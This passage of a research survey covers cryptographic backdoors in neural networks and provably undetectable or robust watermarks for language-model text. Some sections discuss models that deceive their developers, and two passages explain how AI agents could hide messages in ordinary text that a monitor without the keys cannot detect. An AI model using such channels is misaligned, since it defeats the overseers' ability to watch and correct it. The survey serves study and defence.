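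Elicitation may still be infeasible. If C outputs 1 only when a cryptographic hash of the input equals a particular value, finding such an input could take longer than the age of the universe. A small top circuit is therefore not enough to avoid the hardness results, because the functions below it can contain the cryptography. Recognition can also fail if an attacker has altered A to output 0 on a dangerous input.

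Restricting the functions below could help. Suppose A, B and C each read a separate part of the prompt, and each outputs 1 for one random text in a thousand. An analyst could find a suitable text for each part in about 3,000 tries and join them, whereas trying random prompts would take about a billion. But this case may be too easy to count as an answer, since the institute wants a nontrivial setting where elicitation is possible. A useful theorem would need a restriction weak enough to fit real networks but strong enough to exclude cryptography, and the institute has not proposed one. It also asks whether measuring how a model's behaviour responds to changes in its training data could show which changes would bring out a particular behaviour.

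### What the worst case says about trained networks

These impossibility results are about networks that somebody built to be difficult. Christiano and colleagues think ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything like their obfuscated circuits. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) gives a more general argument about attackers who can influence a model only through some of its training labels.

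If training installs a hidden rule in this way, it has learned the rule from labelled examples. A defender with as many examples can learn the rule too by running the same procedure. An attacker therefore cannot install a rule this way if it is too hard for the defender to learn. This argument does not apply to known cryptographic backdoors, because their makers control something other than the examples, such as the weights or the random numbers used in training.

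Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, using secret rules about lists of 16 numbers. When the rule depended on one secret position, the attacker's models followed it with 86–94% accuracy on new lists, and the defender's models recovered it with 85–93% accuracy. When the rule came from a problem used in cryptography, accuracy stayed near 50% for both sides, although the attacker's models had memorised much of their training data.

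The defender in this argument already has examples of triggers, but someone worried that a model will misbehave on an unknown signal usually has none. Kaneko also tried using an existing trigger-search method to find examples. This worked for simpler rules, though it often took more data, and it mostly failed when a trigger had to contain ten particular strings.

The argument also does not directly cover a model that learns to deceive its developers. Nobody labels when such a model should misbehave, so the behaviour would have to come from the model's design and the rest of its training. ARC's game has a similar limitation, because such a model does not turn uncooperative in randomly chosen situations. Christiano and colleagues also find learning-based defences unsatisfying here, since a similar learning process would have produced the deception.

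There are reasons to take the worst case seriously. Christiano and colleagues consider it much more plausible that a trained network would be obfuscated in an informal sense, as the difficulty of reverse-engineering networks suggests. Bogdanov and colleagues show that, if lattice problems are hard, some honestly trained networks have pairs of inputs with similar outputs that no efficient algorithm can find. These networks have a random first layer, which is a standard way to compress data rather than a cryptographic device. However, such pairs are not necessarily dangerous, and the theorem does not cover networks that train their first layer.

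The impossibility results rule out an efficient defence that works for every network, but they give little evidence about how often training produces a network that defeats a given defence. Defenders may also have access to more than the finished weights. In the proof about circuits, anyone with the original key could easily recognise the trigger, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that a record of training might similarly help against deception. ARC's plan to build explanations during training also relies on access to the training process.

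### If the cryptographic assumptions fail

In July 2026, Bogdanov and colleagues wrote that neural networks had not broken any standard cryptographic scheme and that nobody expected them to. That expectation now looks less safe. On 5 December, the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* said that the companies had restricted access to their findings about cryptographic weaknesses. They say the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public. While the findings remain restricted, outsiders cannot check whether they affect the assumptions behind the results on backdoors.

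Those results would not all fail together. The table shows what would happen if somebody found an efficient algorithm for lattice problems:

| Result | Consequence |
|---|---|
| Undetectability against black-box testers | Survives if some other secure signature scheme exists |
| Undetectability in random Fourier feature models | Loses its proof |
| Undetectability in random ReLU networks | No direct effect, since it rests on planted clique |
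| Bogdanov and colleagues' backdoors | Remain undetectable, but other people might be able to find the same pairs of inputs |
| No efficient defence for all polynomial-size circuits | Survives if one-way functions and obfuscation still exist |
| Defence by learning, and removal without detection | No effect, since neither needs cryptography |

A smaller weakness, such as an attack on a scheme that took 2^80 steps instead of 2^128, would mean people needed larger keys, but the theorems would still hold because they only require that no polynomial-time attack exists.

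## Watermarks that leave a model's text statistically unchanged

The cryptography that can hide a backdoor in a model can also hide a watermark in the text the model writes. A watermark is a statistical signal that someone with a secret key can detect. Aaronson developed his watermarking scheme at OpenAI in 2022, a few months before the release of ChatGPT made detecting AI-written text a public concern.

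### How Aaronson came to the problem

OpenAI's alignment team favoured debate, and Sutskever used to ask Aaronson for "the mathematical definition of goodness". Aaronson wanted a more tractable project that addressed a real safety worry, could work in existing models and gave theorists something to prove. He had feared that no such project existed.

He told AXRP that the idea came to him that summer, partly because trolls were convincingly impersonating people on his blog. Language models would make impersonation much easier, along with mass propaganda, personalised spam and cheating on essays. All of these depend on hiding that a model wrote the text, so a way to identify such text would make them harder.

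OpenAI could instead have stored everything its models wrote and searched the records. But people edit what they copy, so the search would have to match short passages, and the results might reveal what other users had been writing. Another option was to train a classifier to recognise AI text. Early classifiers attributed parts of the Bible to AI, and Aaronson expected classifiers to get worse as models learned to write more like people.

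That prediction has not clearly come true. In *Anthropic's LLM watermarking* (2026), Aaronson says he refers colleagues who want to catch cheating students to Pangram, a detector that does not use watermarks. One reader suggested that Pangram works because later training gives chatbots preferences that make their writing distinctive. Another complained that Pangram had attributed much of a children's book by the reader's wife to AI. Unlike a classifier, a watermark can offer a proven limit on such mistakes.

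Watermarking helps people find out where a text came from, but it doesn't make a model honest or safe, so it is not alignment in the usual sense. Some of Aaronson's colleagues objected that they cared about stopping a superintelligence from wiping out humanity, not about stopping undergraduates from cheating. Aaronson replied that watermarking raises the general question of whether anyone can "stamp" an AI so that its outputs are always recognisable. This is a good reason to study the problem, though even a perfect stamp would not show whether the AI was telling the truth.

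### What a watermark has to do

A watermarking scheme should meet four requirements:

1. The detector should almost never flag text that somebody wrote without using the key. A false alarm could lead to an innocent student being accused of cheating.
2. The detector should recognise marked text, without seeing the prompt that produced it.
3. The marked text should be as good as the model's ordinary text.
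4. Nobody without the key should be able to tell a marked model from an unmarked one, even after sending it many prompts.

The last requirement implies the third, because a user who noticed worse writing would have detected the mark. The reverse is not true, because if a company published its key, anyone could detect the mark but the writing would be just as good. Publishing the key would let teachers check essays themselves, but it would also let a cheating student keep editing an essay until the detector stopped flagging it. With the key, someone could also write something offensive, add the watermark and blame the company's model.

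No scheme can put a strong mark on text that is almost fully predictable. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities. *Entropy* measures how unpredictable the pick is. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy, and a choice between two words with probabilities of 99% and 1% has about 0.08 bits. After "The ball rolls down the", a model may give "hill" a probability above 99%. A list of the first 200 prime numbers has almost no entropy apart from its formatting. A person would write the same list, and changing the numbers to add a signal would make it wrong.

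It is less obvious whether computer code has enough entropy to watermark. Aaronson, who gives no measurements, thinks most code has plenty, because programmers can choose variable names and write a + b or b + a. A reader replied, also without measurements, that models tend to copy the conventions of existing code, that formatting tools remove any variation in spacing, and that most names are short.

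### Aaronson's rule for choosing a token

Aaronson's scheme leaves the model's probabilities alone and changes only how the software makes the random pick. It uses a *pseudorandom function*, which turns a secret key and some input into numbers that look random to anyone without the key. For each candidate token, the input is that token and the few tokens before it, and the output is a number r between 0 and 1. If the model gives the candidate a probability of p, the software picks the candidate with the largest value of

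r^(1/p).

Suppose a model is completing the sentence "My bus this morning was":

| Next word | Probability p | Pseudorandom number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| late | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.36 |
| full | 0.3 | 0.7 | about 0.30 |
| early | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.00001 |

The software picks "late". "Full" has a larger r, but the model gives it a lower probability, so the software would pick it here only if its r were above about 0.74.

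A lottery with ten tickets shows why this preserves the probabilities. Each ticket has a random number between 0 and 1, and the highest number wins. "Late" has five tickets, "full" has three and "early" has two, so the words win 50%, 30% and 20% of the time. The highest of five ticket numbers falls below any value t with probability t^5, and so does r^(1/5) for a single random r. We can therefore replace the tickets with a separate r for each word and compare r^(1/5), r^(1/3) and r^(1/2). Raising all three to the tenth power doesn't change which is largest, and gives Aaronson's rule.

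The general proof is one line of calculus. The probability density of a candidate's value at t is p × t^(p − 1), and the chance that every other candidate has a smaller value is t^(1 − p). The candidate therefore wins with probability

∫₀¹ p t^(p − 1) × t^(1 − p) dt = p.

Fu (2024) also proves this with elementary methods in *Theory Proofs for Aaronson's LLM Water Mark Method*, and points out that the rule is essentially the Gumbel-max trick, a standard way of drawing random samples.

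Many people doubt that a watermark can leave the quality of the text unchanged. In 2026 the technology blogger John Gruber argued that a detectable signal in the choice of words would very probably affect the meaning. Aaronson's answer is that the model offers an enormous number of about equally good texts and the software has to pick one somehow, so there was never an original text for the watermark to spoil.

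### How the detector scores a text

The detector has the text and the key but not the prompt, so it cannot work out the probabilities. It can still calculate r for every token in the text. It then adds up

ln(1/(1 − r)),

which is large when r is close to 1.

In unmarked text, r is as likely to be any number between 0 and 1 as any other, and the average score per token is exactly 1. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. A chosen token with p = 1/2 has an r distributed like the larger of two random numbers, and one with p = 1/k has an r distributed like the largest of k. Its average score is then

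1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k.

For p = 1 this is 1, so a token the model was certain about carries no signal. For p = 1/2 it is 1.5, and for p = 1/10 it is about 2.9.

A single token is very weak evidence of a watermark. "Late" had r = 0.6 and scores only 0.92, below the average for unmarked text. But choices like the one about the bus average 1.78 in marked text. A hundred of them would total 178 on average, compared with 100 for unmarked text, where the total typically varies by about 10.

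Now suppose that only one token in ten involves such a choice and the model is certain about the rest. A hundred tokens would average about 108, which could easily be chance. For marked text to average four standard deviations above unmarked text, it would have to be about 2,600 tokens long, compared with 26 if every token involved a choice. This fits the theorem that Aaronson described to AXRP. If the average entropy per token is δ and the detector may be wrong with probability α, the number of tokens needed grows in proportion to

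(1/δ²) × log(1/α).

If the entropy falls to a tenth, the detector therefore needs a hundred times as much text, but making it much more reliable takes relatively little extra text. Jan Hendrik Kirchner, an engineer at OpenAI, built a prototype, and a few hundred tokens seemed to be enough in practice. Aaronson never published a paper on the scheme. He says that by the time he sat down to write one, the field had already absorbed the idea and moved on.

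### Green lists, which shift the probabilities

In early 2023, Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues published a different scheme in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. It uses the previous token to seed a random split of the vocabulary into a green list and a red list. The simplest version never uses a red token. A person who doesn't know the lists would pick green about half the time, so 16 green tokens in a row are strong evidence of a watermark. But if "Obama" is on the red list after "Barack", the model cannot write "Barack Obama".

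The main version only makes green tokens more likely. It adds a constant to each green token's score before the model converts the scores into probabilities. With a constant of 2, this multiplies a green token's odds relative to a red one by about 7.4. If "late" is red and the other two words are green, the probability of "late" falls from 50% to 12%, while "full" rises from 30% to 53%. A red word with a probability of 99% would still have about 93%, so the scheme mainly affects choices where several words are plausible.

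Anyone who can reproduce the lists can detect the mark by counting the green tokens. If half the vocabulary is green, an unmarked text of 200 tokens should have about 100 green ones. With the constant set to 2, texts from a small language model averaged nearly 160. Kirchenbauer and colleagues set the threshold at about 128, where they expected three false alarms per 100,000 unmarked texts, and detected 98.4% of marked texts. Most of the texts they missed had low entropy, typically because the model was repeating something a person had written.

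The false-alarm calculation assumes that each token is an independent test. If "Obama" is green after "Barack", a human-written biography that repeats the name fifty times will seem to contain fifty separate pieces of evidence for a watermark. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest counting each pair of tokens only once. Aaronson's detector needs the same precaution, because a repeated phrase always produces the same r.

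The scheme is simple and easy to test, but it changes what the model is likely to write, so Gruber's objection would have some merit here. *Debiasing Watermarks for Large Language Models via Maximal Coupling* (2024) corrects the bias by combining green lists with a separate pseudorandom number for each token. Others have applied Aaronson's approach to different ways of picking tokens. In *Permute-and-Flip*, Zhao, Li and Wang (2024) propose a new rule for picking tokens and a watermark that leaves the resulting probabilities unchanged.

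### Staying hidden across many responses

Aaronson's scheme has its own weakness, which appears when someone looks at many responses. Each r depends only on the key and a short run of tokens, five in the version he described in 2023. Whenever the same four tokens come before the same choice, the candidates get the same values of r, so the scheme picks the same word. Someone who asked twenty times how the bus was this morning could get "late" every time, which would happen with an unmarked model in only about one in a million sets of twenty. Longer runs of tokens make repeats rarer, but they also make the mark easier to disrupt by editing. The software can also mix in some true randomness, but this weakens the signal.

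Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023) removed this weakness in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*. They call a scheme *undetectable* if the marked model is computationally indistinguishable from the original. The algorithm trying to tell them apart may send as many prompts as it has time for and choose each one after seeing the earlier responses. It also has access to the original model's probabilities, so only the key is secret.

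Their theorem measures the randomness in a particular response x by its *empirical entropy*,

−log₂(probability that the model gives response x).

A response with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has ten bits. If one-way functions exist, then every language model has a watermarking scheme with these properties:

- It is undetectable.
- For any text written independently of the key, the chance of a false alarm is negligible, meaning that it shrinks faster than 1 divided by any polynomial in the key length λ.
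- The chance of producing a response of L bits that has an empirical entropy of at least (4/ln 2) × λ × √L and that the detector misses is also negligible.

The scheme treats text as a string of bits, about 17 for each token in GPT-4's vocabulary. It works as follows:

1. The software begins the response with ordinary random picks and keeps track of their empirical entropy.
2. Once this reaches λ bits, it uses the text so far as an identifier for the response.
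3. For each later bit, it puts the key, the identifier and the bit's position into a pseudorandom function to get a number u between 0 and 1. It writes 1 if u is at most the model's probability of a 1, and otherwise writes 0.
4. The detector tries every possible opening as the identifier. It scores each later bit as ln(1/u) for a 1 and ln(1/(1 − u)) for a 0, and looks for an unusually high total.

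As in Aaronson's scheme, unmarked text scores an average of 1 per bit, and marked text scores higher in proportion to its entropy. But the pseudorandom numbers depend on a long, random opening instead of the preceding few tokens. With a 128-bit key, the chance that a new response has the same opening as any of a billion earlier ones is about 3 in 10^30. Each response therefore gets numbers that look freshly random, even if a user keeps sending the same prompt. If the answer is just "late", the response ends before the marking starts, so it contains no watermark to detect.

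A second version keeps replacing the identifier with more recent text, so the detector can recognise an excerpt with enough entropy. The detector still needs an unaltered stretch of text, so editing can easily disrupt the mark. This weakness led to later work on more robust schemes.

### Why the entropy condition is there

Part of the entropy condition is unavoidable. If a response has ten bits of empirical entropy, the original model gives it about once in 1,024 attempts. A tester could detect a scheme that noticeably changed the frequency of such responses by sending the prompt a million times and counting. Christ and colleagues prove that, in general, if a scheme marks a significant share of responses with at most t bits of empirical entropy, a tester can detect the watermark in time exponential in t.

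The entropy condition applies to each response separately because high average entropy does not ensure that most responses can be marked. Suppose a model refuses to answer 99% of the time and otherwise writes an extremely long random text. Its average entropy can be as high as we like, but no undetectable scheme can mark the refusals without causing false alarms, so at most about 1% of its responses can be marked.

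The factor of √L may not be necessary. It comes from the detector, whose score varies by chance in proportion to the square root of the text's length. A simpler scheme in the same paper avoids this factor by generating whole responses until one has a pseudorandom code beginning with b zeros. But achieving a false-alarm rate of one in a million would take about a million attempts per response. Christ and colleagues left open whether an efficient scheme could have negligible false alarms without the √L.

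With a 128-bit key and choices like the one about the bus, which have about 1.5 bits of entropy each, the theorem guarantees detection only after about four million tokens. This is partly because the proof uses λ for both the key length and the detector's threshold. A practical version could set the two separately and would need far less text. The theorem mainly shows that undetectable watermarks are possible, and doesn't provide parameters for practical use.

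Like the output of a pseudorandom generator, the watermark is detectable by anyone with unlimited time, who could try every key. But the scheme requires only that one-way functions exist, a much weaker assumption than some of the results on backdoors need.

### What has changed since

In 2023, Aaronson posed two further problems on the AXRP podcast. The first was to find a watermark that anyone could check with a public key but only the holder of a private key could insert. Cryptographers have since built such a scheme by embedding a digital signature in the text. The second was to put a watermark into a model's weights, so that the model's text would still carry the mark even if a company published the whole model. *Provably Robust Watermarks for Open-Source Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and colleagues, 2024) presented the first such scheme. It modifies the model's parameters, and a detector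 needs only the model's text.

In August 2026, when Anthropic announced that it was using a watermark descended from Aaronson's, Aaronson still credited Christ, Gunn and Zamir with achieving true cryptographic indistinguishability. He singled out a recent advance in watermarks that depend on a text's meaning, which seem to work but have no theoretical guarantees. In the comments on Aaronson's post, Alex Selby asked whether such a watermark could come with a rigorous limit on false alarms. He thought it perhaps could, for example by comparing a text's score with the scores it would get under random keys. But he expected the faster versions to change the model's probabilities slightly, and versions that kept them unchanged to need more computing power.

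Another reader worried that AI agents could use these techniques to send each other hidden messages, and the mathematics does allow this. If two agents shared 1,024 keys, the sender could mark a long text with one of them, and the receiver could recover ten bits by trying them all. Under the theorem, a monitor without the keys could not efficiently detect the message. This partly answers the UK institute's question about how much a model can hide in ordinary language, but only for a sender that controls how its tokens are picked. A chatbot's developers normally control that step, so the model would have to do the cryptography inside its own network, which the institute suspects is not deep enough. An agent that could run its own copy of a language model would not have that problem.

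## Whether watermarks can survive editing

Anyone who wants to hide that a model wrote a text can edit it. The undetectable scheme from 2023 needs a long unaltered stretch, so a few changes spread through an essay may be enough to hide the mark. A watermark is *robust* to a kind of change if the detector still recognises marked text afterwards. Some changes are much harder to withstand than others:

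- Substitutions replace some words and leave the rest in place.
- Deletions and insertions also shift everything after them, so the detector no longer knows which word was originally the hundredth.
- A paraphrase can keep the meaning while changing most of the words.
- Translation changes nearly all of them, which removes any signal that depends only on the words the model chose.

### Why robustness conflicts with undetectability

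The earlier schemes calculate a pseudorandom number for each choice from the text just before it. Suppose the text is a string of bits and each number depends on the previous 20. If someone flips 10% of the bits at random, about 11% of the runs of 21 bits (a bit and the 20 before it) survive intact, so some of the watermark remains. But runs of 20 bits soon repeat, and the repeats reveal the watermark. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, estimate that repeats first appear after about 2^10, or a thousand, responses. Using the previous 128 bits would delay repeats until about 2^64 responses, but only one in 800,000 runs of 129 bits would survive the same edits.

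Another approach reuses the same secret list of random numbers for every response. The detector can match a text to the list even after heavy editing, but the first number influences the first word of every response in the same way. A company could keep many lists and pick one for each response, but the detector would have to try them all, and an observer who collected enough responses would still find repeats.

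### Codes that look random

An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that the receiver can recover it after some symbols change. This redundancy is normally easy to see. Christ and Gunn introduced *pseudorandom codes*, which hide it from anyone without a key. Such a code has three properties:

1. Without the key, no efficient algorithm can tell codewords from coin tosses, however many it sees.
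2. With the key, the decoder recognises a codeword even after a limited share of its symbols change.
3. The decoder almost never recognises a string that someone chose independently of the key.

Suppose a codeword has six bits and the key consists of three rules. Each rule requires an even number of 1s among three of the bits: bits 1, 2 and 4 for the first rule; bits 2, 3 and 5 for the second; and bits 1, 3 and 6 for the third. The string 101110 satisfies all three rules. If someone flips its fourth bit, it still satisfies the second and third. A random string satisfies each rule half the time.

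Six bits are too few to rule out chance, so take a codeword of 20,000 bits and a key with 10,000 rules. A random string would satisfy about 5,000 of them, give or take 50. If each rule covers t bits and someone flips a share p of the codeword at random, the share of rules that still hold is about

1/2 + (1 − 2p)^t / 2.

With t = 3, about 7,560 rules hold after 10% of the bits flip, and 5,320 after 30%. Both are far above chance.

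But rules about three bits are easy to discover, because an observer with enough codewords could test all of the roughly one trillion ways to choose three positions out of 20,000. Rules about 13 bits would leave about 10^46 possibilities, but the signal would be weaker. About 5,275 rules would still hold after 10% of the bits flipped, and after 30% the excess over chance would be too small to measure. Christ and Gunn make t, the number of bits in each rule, grow with the logarithm of the codeword's length. At that rate, the signal survives in long codewords, and a search of every possible rule can't run in polynomial time.

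The encoder must also flip some bits itself, because an observer could otherwise find the rules with ordinary linear algebra. It must combine each codeword with a fixed random string too, or a string of zeros would satisfy every rule and cause a false alarm.

To mark a text, the software uses a codeword in place of the coin tosses that normally decide what the model writes. Suppose the model gives the next bit a 30% chance of being 1. The software writes 0 if the codeword has a 0 there, and writes 1 with probability 60% if the codeword has a 1. Codeword bits look like fair coin tosses, so a 1 still appears 30% of the time. At positions like this one, the text agrees with the codeword 80% of the time, so the detector can treat the text as a codeword with 20% errors. If an editor then flips a quarter of the bits at random, the error rate rises to 35%.

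Christ and Gunn prove that for any fixed error rate below 50%, there is a pseudorandom code that tolerates it. At 50%, random flips erase all trace of the codeword. Their watermark uses such a code and has the same tolerance for random substitutions, provided that the text has enough entropy. It was the first undetectable watermark to withstand a constant rate of errors.

They also handle random deletions, at any fixed rate below 100%, by encoding each codeword bit as the majority value of a long block of otherwise random-looking bits. The detector divides the remaining text into the same number of equal blocks. These no longer line up exactly with the originals, but each majority is still right more often than not. This method needs much more text, and the proof requires that the text repeat few words.

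### The assumptions, and later codes

The proof that codewords look random relies on a problem called *learning parity with noise* (LPN). Someone picks some secret bits and publishes many random subsets of their positions. Each subset is labeled by whether the secret bits in those positions contain an odd number of 1s, but some labels are wrong. The proof assumes that no efficient algorithm can tell the labels from coin tosses.

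Christ and Gunn need either a strong form of this assumption, covering algorithms that take about 2^√n steps, or the ordinary form plus a second assumption called planted XOR. Planted XOR assumes that nobody can efficiently detect when a collection of otherwise random strings all obey one hidden parity rule. A reviewer pointed out that planted XOR was false for the parameters in the first version of the paper, so they changed the parameters and kept all their results.

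Random deletions are a poor model of an editor who chooses what to cut. *Edit Distance Robust Watermarks via Indexing Pseudorandom Codes*, a 2024 paper, presents a watermark that survives a limited share of insertions, deletions and substitutions in any pattern that does not depend on the key. Each codeword is a list of numbers that give positions in an ordinary binary codeword. The decoder writes a 1 at every listed position and a 0 everywhere else. The order of the list doesn't matter, so deleting one number changes at most one bit. However, this code needs a large alphabet.

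*Improved Pseudorandom Codes from Permuted Puzzles* (2025) proposes a code that uses only two symbols and tolerates such edits. It starts from a well-known kind of code, secretly shuffles the positions, secretly relabels the symbols at each position and replaces some symbols at random. The resulting code also avoids the short parity rules, which an attacker could find by brute force in far less than exponential time. Its security rests on a new conjecture that the result looks random. This conjecture follows from another fairly new one that cryptographers had already used for private database searches.

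Researchers have begun to attack these codes at realistic sizes. In *Concrete Cryptanalysis of the Permuted Reed--Solomon Pseudorandom Code for LLM Watermarking* (2026), Wang and colleagues recovered part of the key in Christ and Gunn's construction, found weak keys that make codewords distinguishable from random strings, and removed the watermark by adding noise. They also note that a real response has a few hundred to a few thousand tokens, and that the language model determines the noise level. So even if LPN is hard, as the theorem requires, a code short enough for a chatbot's answers could be easy to break.

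The codes also work for images. A diffusion image generator starts from a long list of random numbers, and a codeword can be used to set their signs. The detector estimates the original numbers from the image and reads off their signs. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) cites an experimental watermark of this kind. *Provably Secure Diffusion Watermarking Against Removal Adversaries with Batched Detector Access* (2026) considers attackers who can also query the detector.

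*Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* explains why every robust and undetectable watermark requires a pseudorandom code. If a user asks a watermarked model for random bits, the output must look random, and the detector must still recognise it after errors are introduced. A model that meets both requirements is itself a pseudorandom code.

### The impossibility theorem

Zhang, Edelman and colleagues (2023), in *Watermarks in the Sand*, set a higher standard. They call a watermark *strong* if no efficient attacker can remove it without making the response noticeably worse. The attacker doesn't have to preserve the meaning. A student who wants a good grade can hand in a different essay, as long as it is equally good. Zhang and colleagues prove that no watermark is strong if four premises hold:

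1. For any fixed text, the chance that a random key produces a false alarm is at most ε_pos.
2. The attacker can judge whether a text answers the prompt at least as well as the original did.
3. The attacker can make random changes, each of which preserves quality with probability at least ε_pert.
4. A series of quality-preserving changes can lead from any good text to any other, and after enough of them the result no longer depends on the starting point.

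Suppose a prompt has 1,000 equally good answers, and for each key the detector flags ten of them, including the original answer. After enough steps, a random walk that moves only between good answers is about equally likely to be at any of the 1,000. The key doesn't affect where the walk ends, so the chance of ending at a flagged answer is about 1%.

If the walk takes t steps to lose its dependence on the starting point, the attacker has to try on the order of t/ε_pert changes. The theorem gives a success rate of about (1 − ε_pos)/2, or 45% when ε_pos is 10%. The factor of 1/2 is there because the fourth premise only has to hold for originals of at least median quality. If it holds for nearly all originals, the success rate approaches 1 − ε_pos.

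The first premise is the hardest to dispute, because a detector that often flags innocent people is of little use. To support the second, Zhang and colleagues argue that judging an answer is usually no harder than writing it, and that the watermarked model could act as the judge. This is plausible for a school essay but less so for a long technical argument, where a judge may not notice that a change has introduced an error.

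The third premise is easy to satisfy, because most changes can fail as long as some fixed share succeed. It does not hold when a prompt has only one good answer, but no scheme can watermark that answer anyway.

The fourth premise seems the most doubtful. Zhang and colleagues argue that a watermark also needs a large set of good answers to choose from, so the premise should hold wherever watermarking is possible. But a large set can consist of groups that small changes don't connect. There may be no way to turn an essay in favour of a policy into an essay against it through small changes that keep it good at every step. A model can pick either side when it starts writing, so a watermark in the essay's overall argument might survive a walk that stays on one side. Even if all good answers are connected, the theorem doesn't show that t is small for real text.

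Zhang and colleagues also tested the idea on three text watermarks, using news passages of about 200 tokens. For the green-list scheme, the average detection score fell from 6.2 standard deviations above the level for unmarked text to 1.6, below a common detection threshold. With GPT-4 as a separate judge, the originals scored only slightly better. These results support the second and third premises for short news passages. They are weaker evidence for the fourth, because the mark can become undetectable long before the walk loses all connection with its starting point.

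### Why both theorems can be true

Christ and Gunn limit how much the text can change, while Zhang and colleagues limit only how much its quality can drop. After a long enough walk, the new text has no more in common with the codeword than any other good answer does. If the bits look random, the text and the codeword would agree on about half of them, which is exactly where the guarantee for pseudorandom codes ends. Zhang and colleagues call a watermark *weak* if it resists only a specified set of changes, and every robustness theorem above is about a weak watermark.

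The same two results apply to hidden messages between AI systems. Christ and Gunn use their codes to hide a message in a model's text so that the receiver can recover it after random substitutions, so a monitor would not stop the message by swapping a few words. Replacing the text with an independent one of equal quality would stop it, but might also remove content that the receiver legitimately needs.

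### What companies have released

Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text draws several candidates for the next token from the model's probabilities and picks one through a knockout tournament, using pseudorandom scores that depend on a key and the preceding tokens. In 2024 the company published a live test on about 20 million responses from its Gemini chatbot. There was no statistically significant difference between users' ratings of marked and unmarked responses. Anthropic began marking Claude's output worldwide in August 2026, as Stanciuc reported in *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude's output worldwide* (2026). Claude's watermark is based on SynthID, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Is Adding Text Watermarking In ChatGPT and Codex* (2026).

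OpenAI never released Aaronson's watermark. It was concerned that it could lose customers, that rewriting or translation could defeat a watermark, and that detection might be unfair to people who write in English as a second language. The EU AI Act later led OpenAI to change its position. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* (5 October 2026) explains that the Act requires providers to make generated text identifiable by machine. OpenAI announced a new watermark, textGrain, which it planned to add to eligible ChatGPT and Codex text in the EU over the following weeks. Business customers using its API can turn textGrain on anywhere, but it is not a global default. *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that only approved researchers and expert organisations can use the detector, because OpenAI is worried about missed watermarks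 and false alarms.

### Which requirements they meet

The live test is good evidence that SynthID-Text preserves quality as users perceive it, but user ratings can't establish undetectability. SynthID-Text ties its scores to a short run of preceding tokens, so it faces the trade-off that Christ and Gunn describe. OpenAI plans to release textGrain as open source, which should make it easier for outsiders to test.

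Deployed systems have far higher false-alarm rates than the theorems promise. OpenAI reports its results at a target rate of one false alarm per hundred unmarked texts, at which a university that checked 10,000 essays written without AI would wrongly flag about 100. At that rate, the detector found the mark in about 80% of 200-token psychology passages and 95% of 400-token ones, but in substantially fewer mathematics passages, where the model has less choice of words. If the detector's scores follow a bell curve, allowing only one false alarm in a million would reduce detection of the 200-token psychology passages to about 6%. The theorems promise both negligible false alarms and reliable detection, but only for much longer texts.

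None of the systems is robust to thorough rewriting. OpenAI's detection rate falls to 17% when a quarter of the words are changed, according to Rijo's headline figure. If those passages were 200 to 400 tokens long, the edits removed more than half of the signal. This would be expected if textGrain, like Aaronson's scheme, ties each choice to its neighbours, because changing one word would then spoil the signal in several places. According to tianpan.co's *Statistical Watermarking for LLM Output* (2026), a personal blog post, Google describes SynthID-Text as "semi-fragile", and its detector becomes much less confident after thorough rewriting or translation into another language and back. Kanchwala reports in *Anthropic Explains How Claude's New Text Watermark Works & Flags Its Limitations* that Anthropic expects its mark to survive copying and some editing, but that it may not appear in short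 or factual passages.

These are weak watermarks, which can still be useful when nobody is trying to remove them. For example, Zhang and colleagues suggest using them to keep AI-generated text out of the training data for new models.
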